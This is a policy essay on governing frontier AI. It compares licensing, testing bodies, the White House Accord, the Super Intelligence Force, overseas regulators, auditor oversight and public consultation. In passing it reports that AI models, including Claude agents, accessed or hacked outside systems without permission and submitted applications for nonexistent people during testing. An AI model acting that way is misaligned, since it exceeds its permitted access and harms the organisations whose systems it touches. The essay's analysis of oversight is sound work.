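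In July, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a course between the two in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wants a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). At first, developers would voluntarily share their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the assessment had proved effective, all frontier models, including foreign and open ones, would have to pass it before anyone could deploy them in the US market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

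Voluntary review would let testers make mistakes before their results could keep a product off the market. But Hassabis sets no date for the compulsory stage and doesn't explain who would decide when the tests were ready. If developers had a say, they could prolong the voluntary stage for years. A legislature could avoid this by fixing a date in the statute and requiring the standards body to justify any delay.

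The most serious weakness in OpenAI's plan is that developers automatically get permission to release a model if CAISI misses its testing deadline. Suppose that CAISI can run two evaluations at a time, that each takes four weeks, and that the statute allows six. If five developers each submit a model in the same week, CAISI will finish two after four weeks, two more after eight and the last after twelve, so three of the five could go on sale before CAISI has finished testing them. Khan makes the same point without the numbers, and suggests funding CAISI according to its workload or replacing the automatic permission with a time-limited extension. In this example, a four-week extension would leave only one model that could go on sale before its testing was finished.

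Officials with a veto could abuse it or be too cautious, which is a respectable reason for denying CAISI one. Khan acknowledges that the design avoids putting "a single government censor" between a company and its customers. For most harms, publicity beforehand and lawsuits afterwards may be enough. But Khan is right that they don't work for the catastrophic risks that OpenAI's blueprint is mainly about, because a court can't undo a pandemic. A power to delay a release for a limited time, with written reasons and a quick appeal, would address much of the worry about censorship and still let the state stop the worst models.

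### Tests that nobody has written yet

All of these plans depend on tests, and many of the tests don't exist. Khan's main complaint about OpenAI's blueprint is that it leaves others to supply the measurements and thresholds. The blueprint gives special priority to recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, but nobody agrees on how to measure it. Nobody agrees on how to measure loss of control either. The blueprint uses "severe risk" to determine what companies must evaluate, which whistleblowers the law protects and when a company is liable, but it never defines the term.

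Defining such terms can take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, but Khan points out that by June 2026 officials still had not settled what counts as a reportable incident.

OpenAI concedes that reliable ways to measure self-improvement are lacking and wants CAISI to develop them with developers, academics and security agencies. Khan worries about the developers' involvement, because whoever designs the measurement largely decides what counts as dangerous, even if the statute looks neutral. The government needs their expertise, but it can follow Khan's recommendation to publish the methods, have independent researchers validate them and keep the final say over the text.

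The order in which Congress acts also matters. OpenAI wants the federal framework to replace state laws on the same risks, such as SB 53. Congress could pass that clause quickly, but the federal tests could take years to develop. If the clause came into force first, developers would be free of the state rules before the federal ones worked. OpenAI's text makes replacement conditional on a comprehensive federal framework, and a careful drafter would write that condition into the law, for example by keeping SB 53 in force until CAISI had published its tests and completed its first evaluations.

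Testers are also scarce. OpenAI wants private assessors, certified by CAISI, to examine developers periodically, but Khan replies that hardly any qualified assessors exist. With only about five frontier developers, the government could do the work itself, perhaps sooner and with fewer conflicts of interest than a firm paid by the developer it assesses. A House draft bill implies funding of about $100 million a year for CAISI. Khan expects salaries to be the main strain on that budget, because testing a finished model costs far less than training one and the experts can earn more in industry.

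Hassabis comes closer to describing the tests, which would cover cybersecurity, biological threats, deception and attempts to bypass safeguards. The standards body would revise them, perhaps every quarter, and would use benchmark scores to decide which models count as "Frontier-class". This would keep the definition current, but a developer couldn't be sure whether its model qualified until after training and testing it.

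Hassabis also wants the body to keep some tests secret from developers, who might otherwise train their models to pass those tests without making the models any safer. The rule could still be transparent if the standards body published each ability that it tests, the passing score and examples of old questions, and kept only the current questions secret. A driving examiner can similarly publish the skills that a learner must show and the faults that mean failure, without publishing the route.

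Aviation shows the strengths and limits of public criteria. The FAA publishes its airworthiness standards, which engineers have refined over decades of accidents and near misses, so a manufacturer knows in advance what a wing must withstand. Yet the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX, and two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators found that the FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees and had not fully understood the plane's flight-control software. AGI has no comparable safety record to learn from, so a government that copies the aviation system will depend even more heavily on developers' expertise.

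### What each company would gain

Under its own blueprint, OpenAI would gain a single national rule in place of several state laws, including New York's, which gives a regulator the power to make rules. It would also keep control of its releases. The blueprint would bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not gone through a recognised safety evaluation, which would favour companies already working with CAISI. Khan notes that the blueprint's focus on catastrophe leaves out privacy, fraud and lost jobs, the harms behind most of the rules that cost an AI company money. But the blueprint also includes duties that OpenAI could have left out, such as annual audits, and opposes any blanket protection from liability.

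Anthropic has built its reputation on caution, and a strict test would put some of the burden of that caution on its rivals. It also has investors to consider. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that in its leaked share prospectus the company set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But a government able to block releases could block Anthropic's too, so the proposal isn't simply a way to hold back competitors.

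Google can afford the industry funding that Hassabis proposes more easily than almost anyone. The leading developers would help design the first tests, and they could use the "Frontier Lab" label, which he describes as a mark of prestige, in their marketing. A body that coordinated a slowdown might also protect them legally, because competitors who agree to hold back products risk breaking antitrust law. Exempting start-ups and universities limits the damage to smaller firms until one of them builds a frontier model and has to pass the tests. Khan raises the same problem with OpenAI's plan, which doesn't settle where the threshold lies or who pays for compliance.

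Legislators should look most closely at the clauses that determine when federal law replaces state law, who writes the tests, and what happens when the tester is late, because these are where a company's interest differs from the public's.

### The White House Accord

The six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026 accepted none of these outside controls. They were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but didn't sign.

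Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the commitments, which come in four layers:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensures that they don't hack other systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
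3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the measures into law later, but committed to them regardless. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump called it morally binding.

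The accord's four layers resemble the checks on a listed company's accounts, which include internal controls, an internal audit team, an outside auditor and an audit committee of the board. Those checks have worked fairly well, but they have supports that the accord lacks: published auditing standards, an auditor's opinion in the annual report, and a regulator that inspects the auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord has no common auditor appointed by the government and no single method of testing. The companies promise that the arrangement will give the public confidence, but the auditor's findings go to the board, and none of the four layers requires the company to show them to the public or the state.

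The original commitments had no dates, so a planner could do little with them. On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies to set some. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the White House's account of them:

| By | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
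| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance |

(The White House listed SpaceX where the accord has xAI, another of Elon Musk's companies.)

These dates are an improvement, because by New Year's Day a journalist can ask each company who its auditor is. But the deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the deadline for the minimum standards, so the auditor may have little to audit against at first. The board committee may also review the company's compliance before the standards are ready. The verb "aim" allows a company to miss the meeting without breaking its word.

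### For and against self-policing

Voluntary rules are quick to adopt. The companies signed the accord within four months of OpenAI's blueprint, and no legislature could have written, debated and passed a licensing law in that time. Companies also know their own models best, and can change a standard next month if it turns out to be foolish. A bad test written into statute is much harder to correct. Lawmakers can also learn from voluntary practice which checks are workable before making them compulsory, which is the reasoning behind Hassabis's first stage.

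A public promise can also have some legal force. American law forbids companies to deceive consumers, so a company that advertised that it followed the accord while ignoring it might face a lawsuit. Customers can also write the commitments into contracts. Basu reports that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, welcomed the accord because the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

Much of the case against relying on promises comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI wrote in its June blueprint that the world needs "more than voluntary commitments", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start" when he signed it. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had already reported four cases in which its Claude models accessed other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents during testing. According to Basu, the *New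 York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began to hack outside systems.

Those incidents weaken the argument that companies can judge when to stop, but they don't prove that compulsory rules would have worked better, since several happened while SB 53 was in force. A developer that holds back a model takes the whole loss, while its rivals gain customers and other people get most of the safety benefit. A promise doesn't change these incentives unless the developer loses something by breaking it. It also doesn't bind developers that never made it, including Microsoft and every developer in China.

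Self-regulation can be compulsory, as with FINRA. A federal statute generally requires stockbrokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, obey its rules and pay its fines. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force may let the AI industry set up its own self-regulatory organisation. However, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force has no statutory authority. Without a statute, a developer could refuse to join such a body, or leave when the body objected to a release.

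Voluntary rules are a sensible way to try out audits and tests, but they do little to stop a company that has decided to take a risk. A government that relies on them should set a date for deciding whether to replace them with law.

### Reasons and appeals

| Model | Criteria public? | Who decides? | Reasons published? | Can outsiders challenge it? | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI licence discussed in the Delphi survey | Some, but no test for "proof" of safety | National authority, under UN certification | No duty in the summary of requirements | No route in the summary | No licence |
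| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI would still have to write most of them | The developer | Developer publishes findings and its response | Mainly by suing after severe harm | Developer may release anyway |
| Aviation, Anthropic's model | Yes | The government | Yes for safety orders; much test data stays private | People with a substantial interest can go to court | No certificate, or a grounding |
| Hassabis's standards body | Broad topics so far | The standards body | Not specified | Not specified | No penalty at first; later, no US release |
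| White House Accord | Companies set their own | Each company | Reports go to the board | No | Company should fix the problem; no penalty |

OpenAI's plan is better at giving reasons than one might expect, since it would make the evaluator's findings public. But those findings would be published by the company that wants to release the model. CAISI should publish its own summary on the same day so readers can check whether the developer has left out an awkward result. Khan suggests a similar check on companies' transparency reports, in which a regulator would receive an unredacted copy and someone would settle disputes over what a company may remove.

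Hassabis could fill two gaps in his proposal by borrowing more from FINRA. When FINRA wants to change a rule, the SEC generally publishes the proposal and invites comments before deciding whether to approve it. A broker whom FINRA punishes can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court. A standards body for AI could use similar procedures with shorter deadlines.

But appeals of this kind mainly help the regulated company. A developer that loses a licence or fails a test has money at stake, lawyers and a clear right to sue. A citizen who thinks the authority approved a dangerous model has none of these, and an American court would probably rule that a risk shared by everyone isn't a personal enough injury to let her sue. If the authority faces lawsuits only when it refuses approval, it has a reason to approve. This would apply to a licence, an aviation-style test and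 the compulsory version of Hassabis's plan.

A legislature can correct some of that imbalance by letting outsiders challenge approvals as well as refusals. It could allow a few recognised bodies, such as universities, consumer groups and state attorneys general, to ask for a review within a week or two of a decision. They would have to identify a specific error, such as testers leaving out a required test or allowing the model one attempt where the rules call for ten. The authority would answer in writing and could suspend the release if the error was serious. Some evidence would have to stay confidential. A company might also use a friendly group to delay a competitor's launch, which is a reason to keep the list of bodies short and the deadlines tight.

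## Who writes, tests, enforces and reviews the rules

If a university challenges the approval of a frontier model, someone other than the officials who approved it should rule on the challenge. Other regulatory jobs can conflict in the same way. Officials who wrote a safety test may be reluctant to report that it doesn't work, and a ministry that wants AI investment may be slow to fine an investor.

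A government should make clear which body writes, tests, enforces and reviews its AGI rules, because each job produces documents that people outside government depend on. It doesn't need a separate agency for each job, and a small country couldn't staff them all.

| Job | What the body should publish | Main readers |
|---|---|---|
| Writing rules | The text, the reasons for each threshold and a log of changes | Engineers and company lawyers |
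| Testing models | Methods and results, without details that would help an attacker | Engineers, and officials deciding on a release |
| Enforcing | Each decision with its reasons, and yearly counts of investigations | Companies and citizens |
| Supervising auditors | A register of auditors, who pays them and how their work held up on inspection | Insurers, investors and regulators |
| Coordinating ministries | Who is responsible for what, with dates and budgets | Planners |
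| Hearing appeals | Rulings, and how to bring a case | Anyone thinking of appealing |
| Reviewing the whole | What the rules achieved and cost, and the government's reply | Legislators and citizens |

Test results are the easiest of these to leave unpublished, because hardly anyone notices when a test report is missing. A company that has to pay a fine, by contrast, will complain if the regulator gives no reasons.

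### The EU, Britain and Japan

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, does more of these jobs than most comparable bodies. It organised the drafting of the code of practice for general-purpose models. It can also demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model itself. The Commission can fine the developer or require it to restrict or withdraw the model.

As an outside check, the AI Act lets a scientific panel of independent experts send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. Panel members must be independent of AI developers and publish their interests. The Commission may investigate after an alert, but it doesn't have to. A legislature that copies the panel should require a public answer to every alert within a fixed time, with sensitive details removed, because a worrying alert could otherwise go unanswered.

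As with licences, the company that loses money from a decision has the strongest right of appeal. A developer facing a fine can reply to the Commission's preliminary findings and then go to the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Businesses that build products on a model can complain to the office about its developer.

Testing and enforcement have so far been separate in Britain, mainly because the government does not enforce rules on frontier models. The AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests these models by agreement with their developers. It publishes some of its results, along with Inspect, free software that lets other engineers run similar tests. It cannot demand access to a model, block a release or fine anyone.

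Under this arrangement, developers have less reason to hide a weakness, because the testers can't punish them. But a developer can also refuse access, and no official has a specific duty to act if the institute finds something alarming. Some MPs want a separate regulator with the power to halt a deployment, which would fill that gap and leave the testing to the institute.

Japan is strongest on coordination. Its AI Promotion Act of 2025 set up an AI Strategic Headquarters, which the prime minister leads and every cabinet minister belongs to. The headquarters drafts a national AI plan, which the government must publish once the cabinet approves it. A planner in a regional hospital can therefore look in one place for what each ministry intends. The Act has no fines. Officials can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and can give companies guidance, while existing ministries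 enforce existing laws. An engineer learns much less, since a plan for the whole economy doesn't set pass marks for particular tests.

### A testing office that stopped publishing

The United States also has a testing office, CAISI, but its work has become harder to see. It recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported on 8 November that the center had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. The Commerce Department hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the center's parent institute is now also its acting director.

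CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. If an evaluator costs $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, $10 million would cover 40 evaluators and leave nothing for computing.

The line of command has also become unclear. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited the two men to co-manage the center. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. By November, two former officials had told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had been asked to report to a White House office "informally". An informal arrangement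 is bad for transparency because there may be no order for an outsider to read or a court to review.

Cairncross's office would then be involved in nearly everything. According to Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, the office reportedly led much of the drafting of the June executive order on frontier models, with a staff of a few dozen. He now also helps run the group that follows up on the White House Accord. If CAISSI found that a signatory had broken its promises, the finding would go to an official responsible for making the accord work.

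Some people welcome the move because officials closer to the president may get more attention and money. They may be right, since the center had little of either at Commerce. Critics worry that the White House could alter or bury findings that the industry dislikes. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but the protections against it have weakened. Senator Ron Wyden (2026) complained to Lutnick in October that the Commerce Department had quietly removed explicit bans on political interference from its scientific integrity policy. His letter is mostly about the census and doesn't name CAISI, though it names the center's parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

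### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced a new coordinating body, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October, with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as chair. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as members, and former AI czar David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as outside participants. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also names Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

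The Super Intelligence Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, which gave it 120 days to send Trump a report, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The report is therefore due by 12 February 2027. Counting from Trump's announcement instead would give 1 February. The report must cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. The force has also asked the president's science advisers for a separate report on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability".

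Its most practical project is an incident-reporting system, which Michael is to build so that developers warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) and similar problems. The system would cover far more than California's SB 53, which mostly covers incidents involving a death, an injury or a catastrophe.

The first case shows why the government might want a broader rule. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing between May and August. Nobody was hurt, so SB 53 probably wouldn't have required a report, but the State Department would surely want to know that some applications were for people who didn't exist. Clayton said the government had told Anthropic to help the affected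 organizations patch their systems.

The force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". But the first meeting did not cover new laws or rules, and the charter reportedly only raises the question of whether the law should require companies to report. A company can't tell how many days count as a delay, whether a failed jailbreak is an incident, or what happens if it doesn't report. Until the force publishes a definition of an incident, a deadline and an address for reports, engineers have less guidance than they do under SB 53.

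The force's own powers are just as unclear. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* noted in October that Trump's announcement didn't mention the force's authority or give it a role in enforcing the accord. The White House had released little detail even after the charter was adopted. Press accounts of the charter give no budget or staff numbers and mention no public version of the force's findings. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that it lacks a durable strategy backed by Congress. That matters because a president can dissolve such a body as quickly as he created it.

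Some of its members do have legal powers in their other jobs. Ferguson's FTC, for example, can sue companies that deceive consumers. The Justice Department has also set up a Super Intelligence Task Force to work with Clayton's. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) quotes the founding memo, which gives the department's task force six functions, including organising criminal and civil enforcement and recommending priorities. If that task force asks, prosecutors should notify it when they open an AI case and before they bring charges or settle. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* explains that they can skip this in an emergency.

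Central coordination can stop two offices from giving a company contradictory orders. But under the memo, the task force also advises on legislation that promotes AI "without burdensome regulation" and absorbs an earlier group the administration created to challenge state AI laws. A prosecutor who wants to charge an American developer may have to consult colleagues whose other job is to protect the industry from regulation.

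### Advice for the force

Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, gives the most detailed public advice in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*. He thinks a self-regulatory organisation of the accord's six signatories could work if the government avoids five traps. These concern who sets the standards, whether the public and allies accept them, how the government responds to incidents, the safety of models that anyone can download, and competition with China.

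On standards, Nguyen warns that nobody will trust six companies to define safety and then judge themselves. He thinks that the companies, left alone, would measure whether AI can develop itself, what it can do in hacking, biology and chemistry, and whether people can control it. Security agencies would also want to know whether a model can work out classified information, and civil society groups would want to know whether it leaks personal data. He suggests that a national laboratory or a federally funded research centre represent the security agencies' priorities, and that civil society groups nominate an organisation to represent theirs.

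To make the standards legitimate, he would add a second class of members to advise on them, including banks and hospitals that use frontier models, government laboratories and public-interest groups. If the companies rejected their advice, these members could object publicly or take the matter to an overseer whom the force appoints. Allied bodies such as the British institute would get a forum too. He also wants the force and the industry to agree on how companies report major incidents.

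The right to object in public is the best of these ideas because it costs little and a hospital's written objection would give journalists and legislators a specific dispute to follow. The overseer is the weakest part of the plan. The force also has to keep the United States ahead in AI, so a hospital that wanted a stricter, slower test would be appealing to an official with a reason to prefer a faster one. An overseer appointed by Congress for a fixed term would be more credible.

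### Promotion and regulation

From 1954, Congress made a single agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, responsible both for encouraging private companies to build nuclear power plants and for licensing the plants and keeping them safe.

The conflict affected what the public could learn. In the mid-1960s the commission had scientists update a 1957 study of the worst accident a reactor could have. The new estimates were much worse because reactors had grown, and the commission didn't release them until 1973. In hearings that began in 1972, some of the commission's own experts testified that they doubted its rules on emergency cooling, which is supposed to stop a reactor core from melting if it loses its normal coolant.

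In 1974 Congress voted to break up the Atomic Energy Commission. It gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and development to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

The results were mixed. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential inquiry found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the new regulator, which had inherited many of its staff. Later critics made the opposite complaint, that a regulator with no responsibility for energy supply had little reason to approve anything. In 2024 Congress told the regulator to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. The break-up removed an obvious reason to hide bad news and made clear which agency had to answer for safety, though it didn't guarantee good judgement.

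Japan learned a similar lesson from the Fukushima disaster of 2011. Its nuclear safety agency had belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and the government replaced it with a separate regulator the next year.

Most AI bodies still combine promoting AI with overseeing it. The EU AI Office supports European AI companies as well as supervising developers. The British institute belongs to the department that tries to attract AI investment, and Japan's headquarters has promotion in the title of its founding law. When CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with American ones in September 2025, Lutnick presented the results as proof that American AI dominates. The tests may have been sound, but a reader abroad could reasonably wonder whether his department would have published the results if DeepSeek's models had done better.

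The best argument against dividing the work between two bodies is that there are too few qualified testers to staff both. If CAISSI's $10 million were split between two teams, each could afford about 20 people at the cost assumed above. A regulator without good engineers would also lose independence, because it would depend on developers to explain their own models. People who also work on the uses of AI may be better at recognising when a rule blocks something harmless.

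This is a good argument for sharing testers, but not for letting them decide what to do with the results. A country can have one testing institute that works for every ministry, a separate regulator that decides whether to stop a model, and an economics ministry that promotes the industry. The institute's director should have a fixed term, so that nobody can dismiss her because of a bad result, and should be able to publish without a minister's permission. A country too small for this could rely on an ally's tests and make the final decision itself. Japan's arrangement is tolerable while its headquarters has no power to approve or stop a model, but it wouldn't be if parliament granted that power.

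### Who audits the auditors

Governments short of experts can also have private firms audit developers. Illinois's SB 315 makes audits compulsory, and California's two audit laws are SB 813 and AB 1405. A compulsory audit guarantees auditors some business but doesn't make them strict, since a developer can still look for the most lenient firm.

Financial auditing shows how outside review can fail. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts, and in 2002 Congress created a board to register and inspect the auditors of listed companies. In 2023 the board's inspectors found that in about 46 percent of the audits they reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the overall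 rate is probably lower. But these audits fell short even though the firms had detailed standards to follow, which AI auditors don't yet have.

The California laws began as two different answers to this problem. In its 2025 draft, AB 1405 would have had a state agency keep a public register of AI auditors and let people report misconduct by them. SB 813, in its own 2025 draft, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and withdraw the approval if a body lost its independence from the industry. A developer could have used the certificate as a defence in some lawsuits over injury or damage. (California bills often change a great deal before they reach the governor, so developers and auditors should work from the texts that Newsom signed.)

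Buyers can use a register to find out who an auditor is, but not whether an audit was any good. To learn that, someone has to repeat some of the tests from a sample of audits. These checks matter even more if a certificate protects a developer in court, because a careless audit could then leave an injured person without compensation.

Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, asked the Associated Press what role government testing has if companies hire their own evaluators. One sensible role is checking the auditors' work. A small government office can't test every model, but it can retest enough of them to catch bad auditors. It should publish the results under each audit firm's name. Auditors should also list the access they asked for and the access they received, since developers can currently limit what outside evaluators see or stop using them.

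### What a legislature can do

A legislature can question all of these bodies, set their budgets and change the laws they work under. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (January 2026), a charter for a hearing with Kratsios, set out the hearing's purpose and main questions in advance. This is a good habit because citizens can compare the questions with the answers.

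Officials don't always answer Congress. In August, Congress began asking why CAISSI's public reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press still had no explanation to report. In a separate dispute, House Science Committee Democrats demanded that the commerce and energy secretaries respond to overdue requests (*Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests*, 2026). The Democrats were in the minority, so they couldn't issue subpoenas on their own.

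That will change in January. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours and favours much stricter AI rules, says the November elections left the Democrats with at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats. Their committee chairs will be able to compel testimony. Wiblin would ask developers which models they are training, how much compute they are using, and whether they have withheld any embarrassing safety tests. Congress should also ask CAISSI that last question. The Senate can also ask nominees for senior posts about AI and refuse to confirm them.

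The quickest way to strengthen a testing office is to give it more money. Wiblin suggests funding CAISSI through a bill that the president can hardly veto, such as the annual defence bill. In March, the right-wing America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) urged Congress to give the center more money, a basis in law and protection from political turnover. OpenAI has also asked for more funding. A legislature can attach conditions to the money, for instance that CAISSI publish its methods. But a hostile majority can also cut a regulator's funding until it can't do its job, without voting to abolish it.

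Changing the law is harder. Even if every Democrat voted for an AI bill, it would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that overcome a filibuster. Overriding a Trump veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin expects that a bill able to win that many votes today might be too weak to be much use. That worry is fair for a licensing law, but less so for narrow disclosure duties.

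Legislators can't inspect every agency themselves, so they also need someone else to review the whole system. The AI Act requires the Commission to evaluate its own AI Office by August 2028 and report to the European Parliament and the member states. The EU's Court of Auditors would be more independent. Congress can ask the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies on its behalf, to check whether CAISSI has the staff and access it needs and whether anyone acts on CAISSI's findings.

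Congress could make that review much easier by adding a short clause to a funding bill. The clause would require CAISI to publish a summary of each evaluation within, say, 30 days of the model's release, or to tell Congress in writing why it can't.

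## Consulting the public and experts

Frontier developers employ people to tell governments what they think of AGI rules, so they give their views without being asked. Novelists, nurses and small security firms mostly hear about a rule once it is finished, so a government that wants their views has to ask for them. Who answers depends a good deal on how the government asks.

| Method | How it works | Whom it reaches |
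|---|---|---|
| Written consultation | The government publishes questions or a draft, and anyone may reply by a deadline; at best it then publishes the replies and its response | People who hear about it and have time to write |
| Expert drafting group | Appointed specialists write the text and revise it after comments from participants | Specialists, companies and campaign groups that can keep turning up |
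| Citizens' assembly | Randomly selected people hear from experts, discuss the question and vote on recommendations | A cross-section of the public, but very few people |
| Online voting tool, such as Polis | Participants vote on each other's short statements, and software groups those who vote alike | Anyone online who wants to join |

Written consultation is the most familiar method, but it often reaches few people. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared three national consultations on AI. Australia received 510 submissions, Colombia received 73, and the United States received 326 on models that anyone can download. Individuals wrote 74 percent of the American submissions, while academics wrote more than half of the Colombian ones. None of the three governments advertised its call widely, and Aaronson and Moreno found little sign that officials had acted on the comments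 or told people what became of them. Australia also held a virtual town hall with 345 participants and several smaller meetings, but it released no details of who attended.

### What random selection adds

Suppose that 10 percent of people think the government should ban AGI. Each member of a randomly selected panel then has a 90 percent chance of not holding that view, so the chance that nobody on a panel of 30 holds it is:

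0.9^30 ≈ 0.04

A randomly chosen panel of 30 people has about a 4 percent chance of missing a view held by 10 percent of the public. With 60 members, the chance falls to about 0.2 percent. But a panel of 30 will miss a view held by 1 percent of people about three times in four. A panel is therefore a poor way to hear from small groups with special knowledge, such as people who test models for a living, and the organisers should call them as witnesses.

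Nobody can calculate such a figure for a self-selected consultation, however many people reply, because nobody knows how likely each person was to reply. Trump's Truth Social poll on "super intelligence", for example, can't show what Americans prefer to call AI.

Real panels differ from the calculation because people can decline to join. If supporters of a ban accept invitations half as often as everyone else, they make up about 5 percent of those who accept, and the chance that the panel includes none of them rises from 4 percent to about 20 percent. Organisers usually choose among the volunteers so that the panel matches the population by age, sex, region and education. Some also ask about attitudes at sign-up and match on the answers, which would help here.

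Belgium tried a citizens' panel on AI in 2024, while it held the EU's rotating presidency. Sixty randomly selected people met over three weekends between February and April and agreed on messages for policymakers. But the European Parliament approved the AI Act on 13 March, while the panel was still meeting, so its members couldn't change the Act. In 2025, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab organised a public forum on AI agents with companies including Microsoft and Meta. Those companies can change their products in response, but they can't give the public a say in legislation. A government that wants an assembly to affect a rule has to hold the assembly before the important decisions and promise a written reply to each recommendation.

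### Drafting the EU's code of practice

The EU's code for general-purpose AI models shows the potential and the risks of having an expert group draft rules. Thirteen independent experts led four working groups and wrote the text. According to the European Commission, nearly 1,000 participants attended the opening meeting on 30 September 2024. Participants could comment in meetings or in writing, usually within two weeks.

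| Version | Date | Written comments before it |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 427, from an opening consultation |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 354 |
| Third draft | March 2025 | 336 |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | Comments on the third draft, due by 30 March |

(The counts come from the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).)

The main complaint was about access. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, interviewed insiders and obtained companies' lobbying papers. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that companies developing the models had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the working groups. About 350 other organisations could not attend, and insiders said the promised minutes never arrived. In their own meetings, these organisations submitted questions beforehand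 through an online tool and voted for the ones they wanted answered. They couldn't unmute themselves. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers Council asked for a full list of participants and didn't get one, so she wrote down the names on the screen and looked people up afterwards to find allies.

The industry complained too. *Looming challenges for the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, pointed out that model developers were only about 4 percent of the participants, although the code was for them. Both complaints can be accurate, because the other one was about meetings with the code's drafters, not the number of participants.

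*Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that a Commission spokesperson denied any "structural favouring" and said that all participants had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's announcement of the second draft, which mentions "Provider Workshops" alongside the working groups. Separate workshops are defensible, since a developer knows whether a proposed test is practical and may not want to explain its security in front of competitors, but withholding the minutes is much harder to defend.

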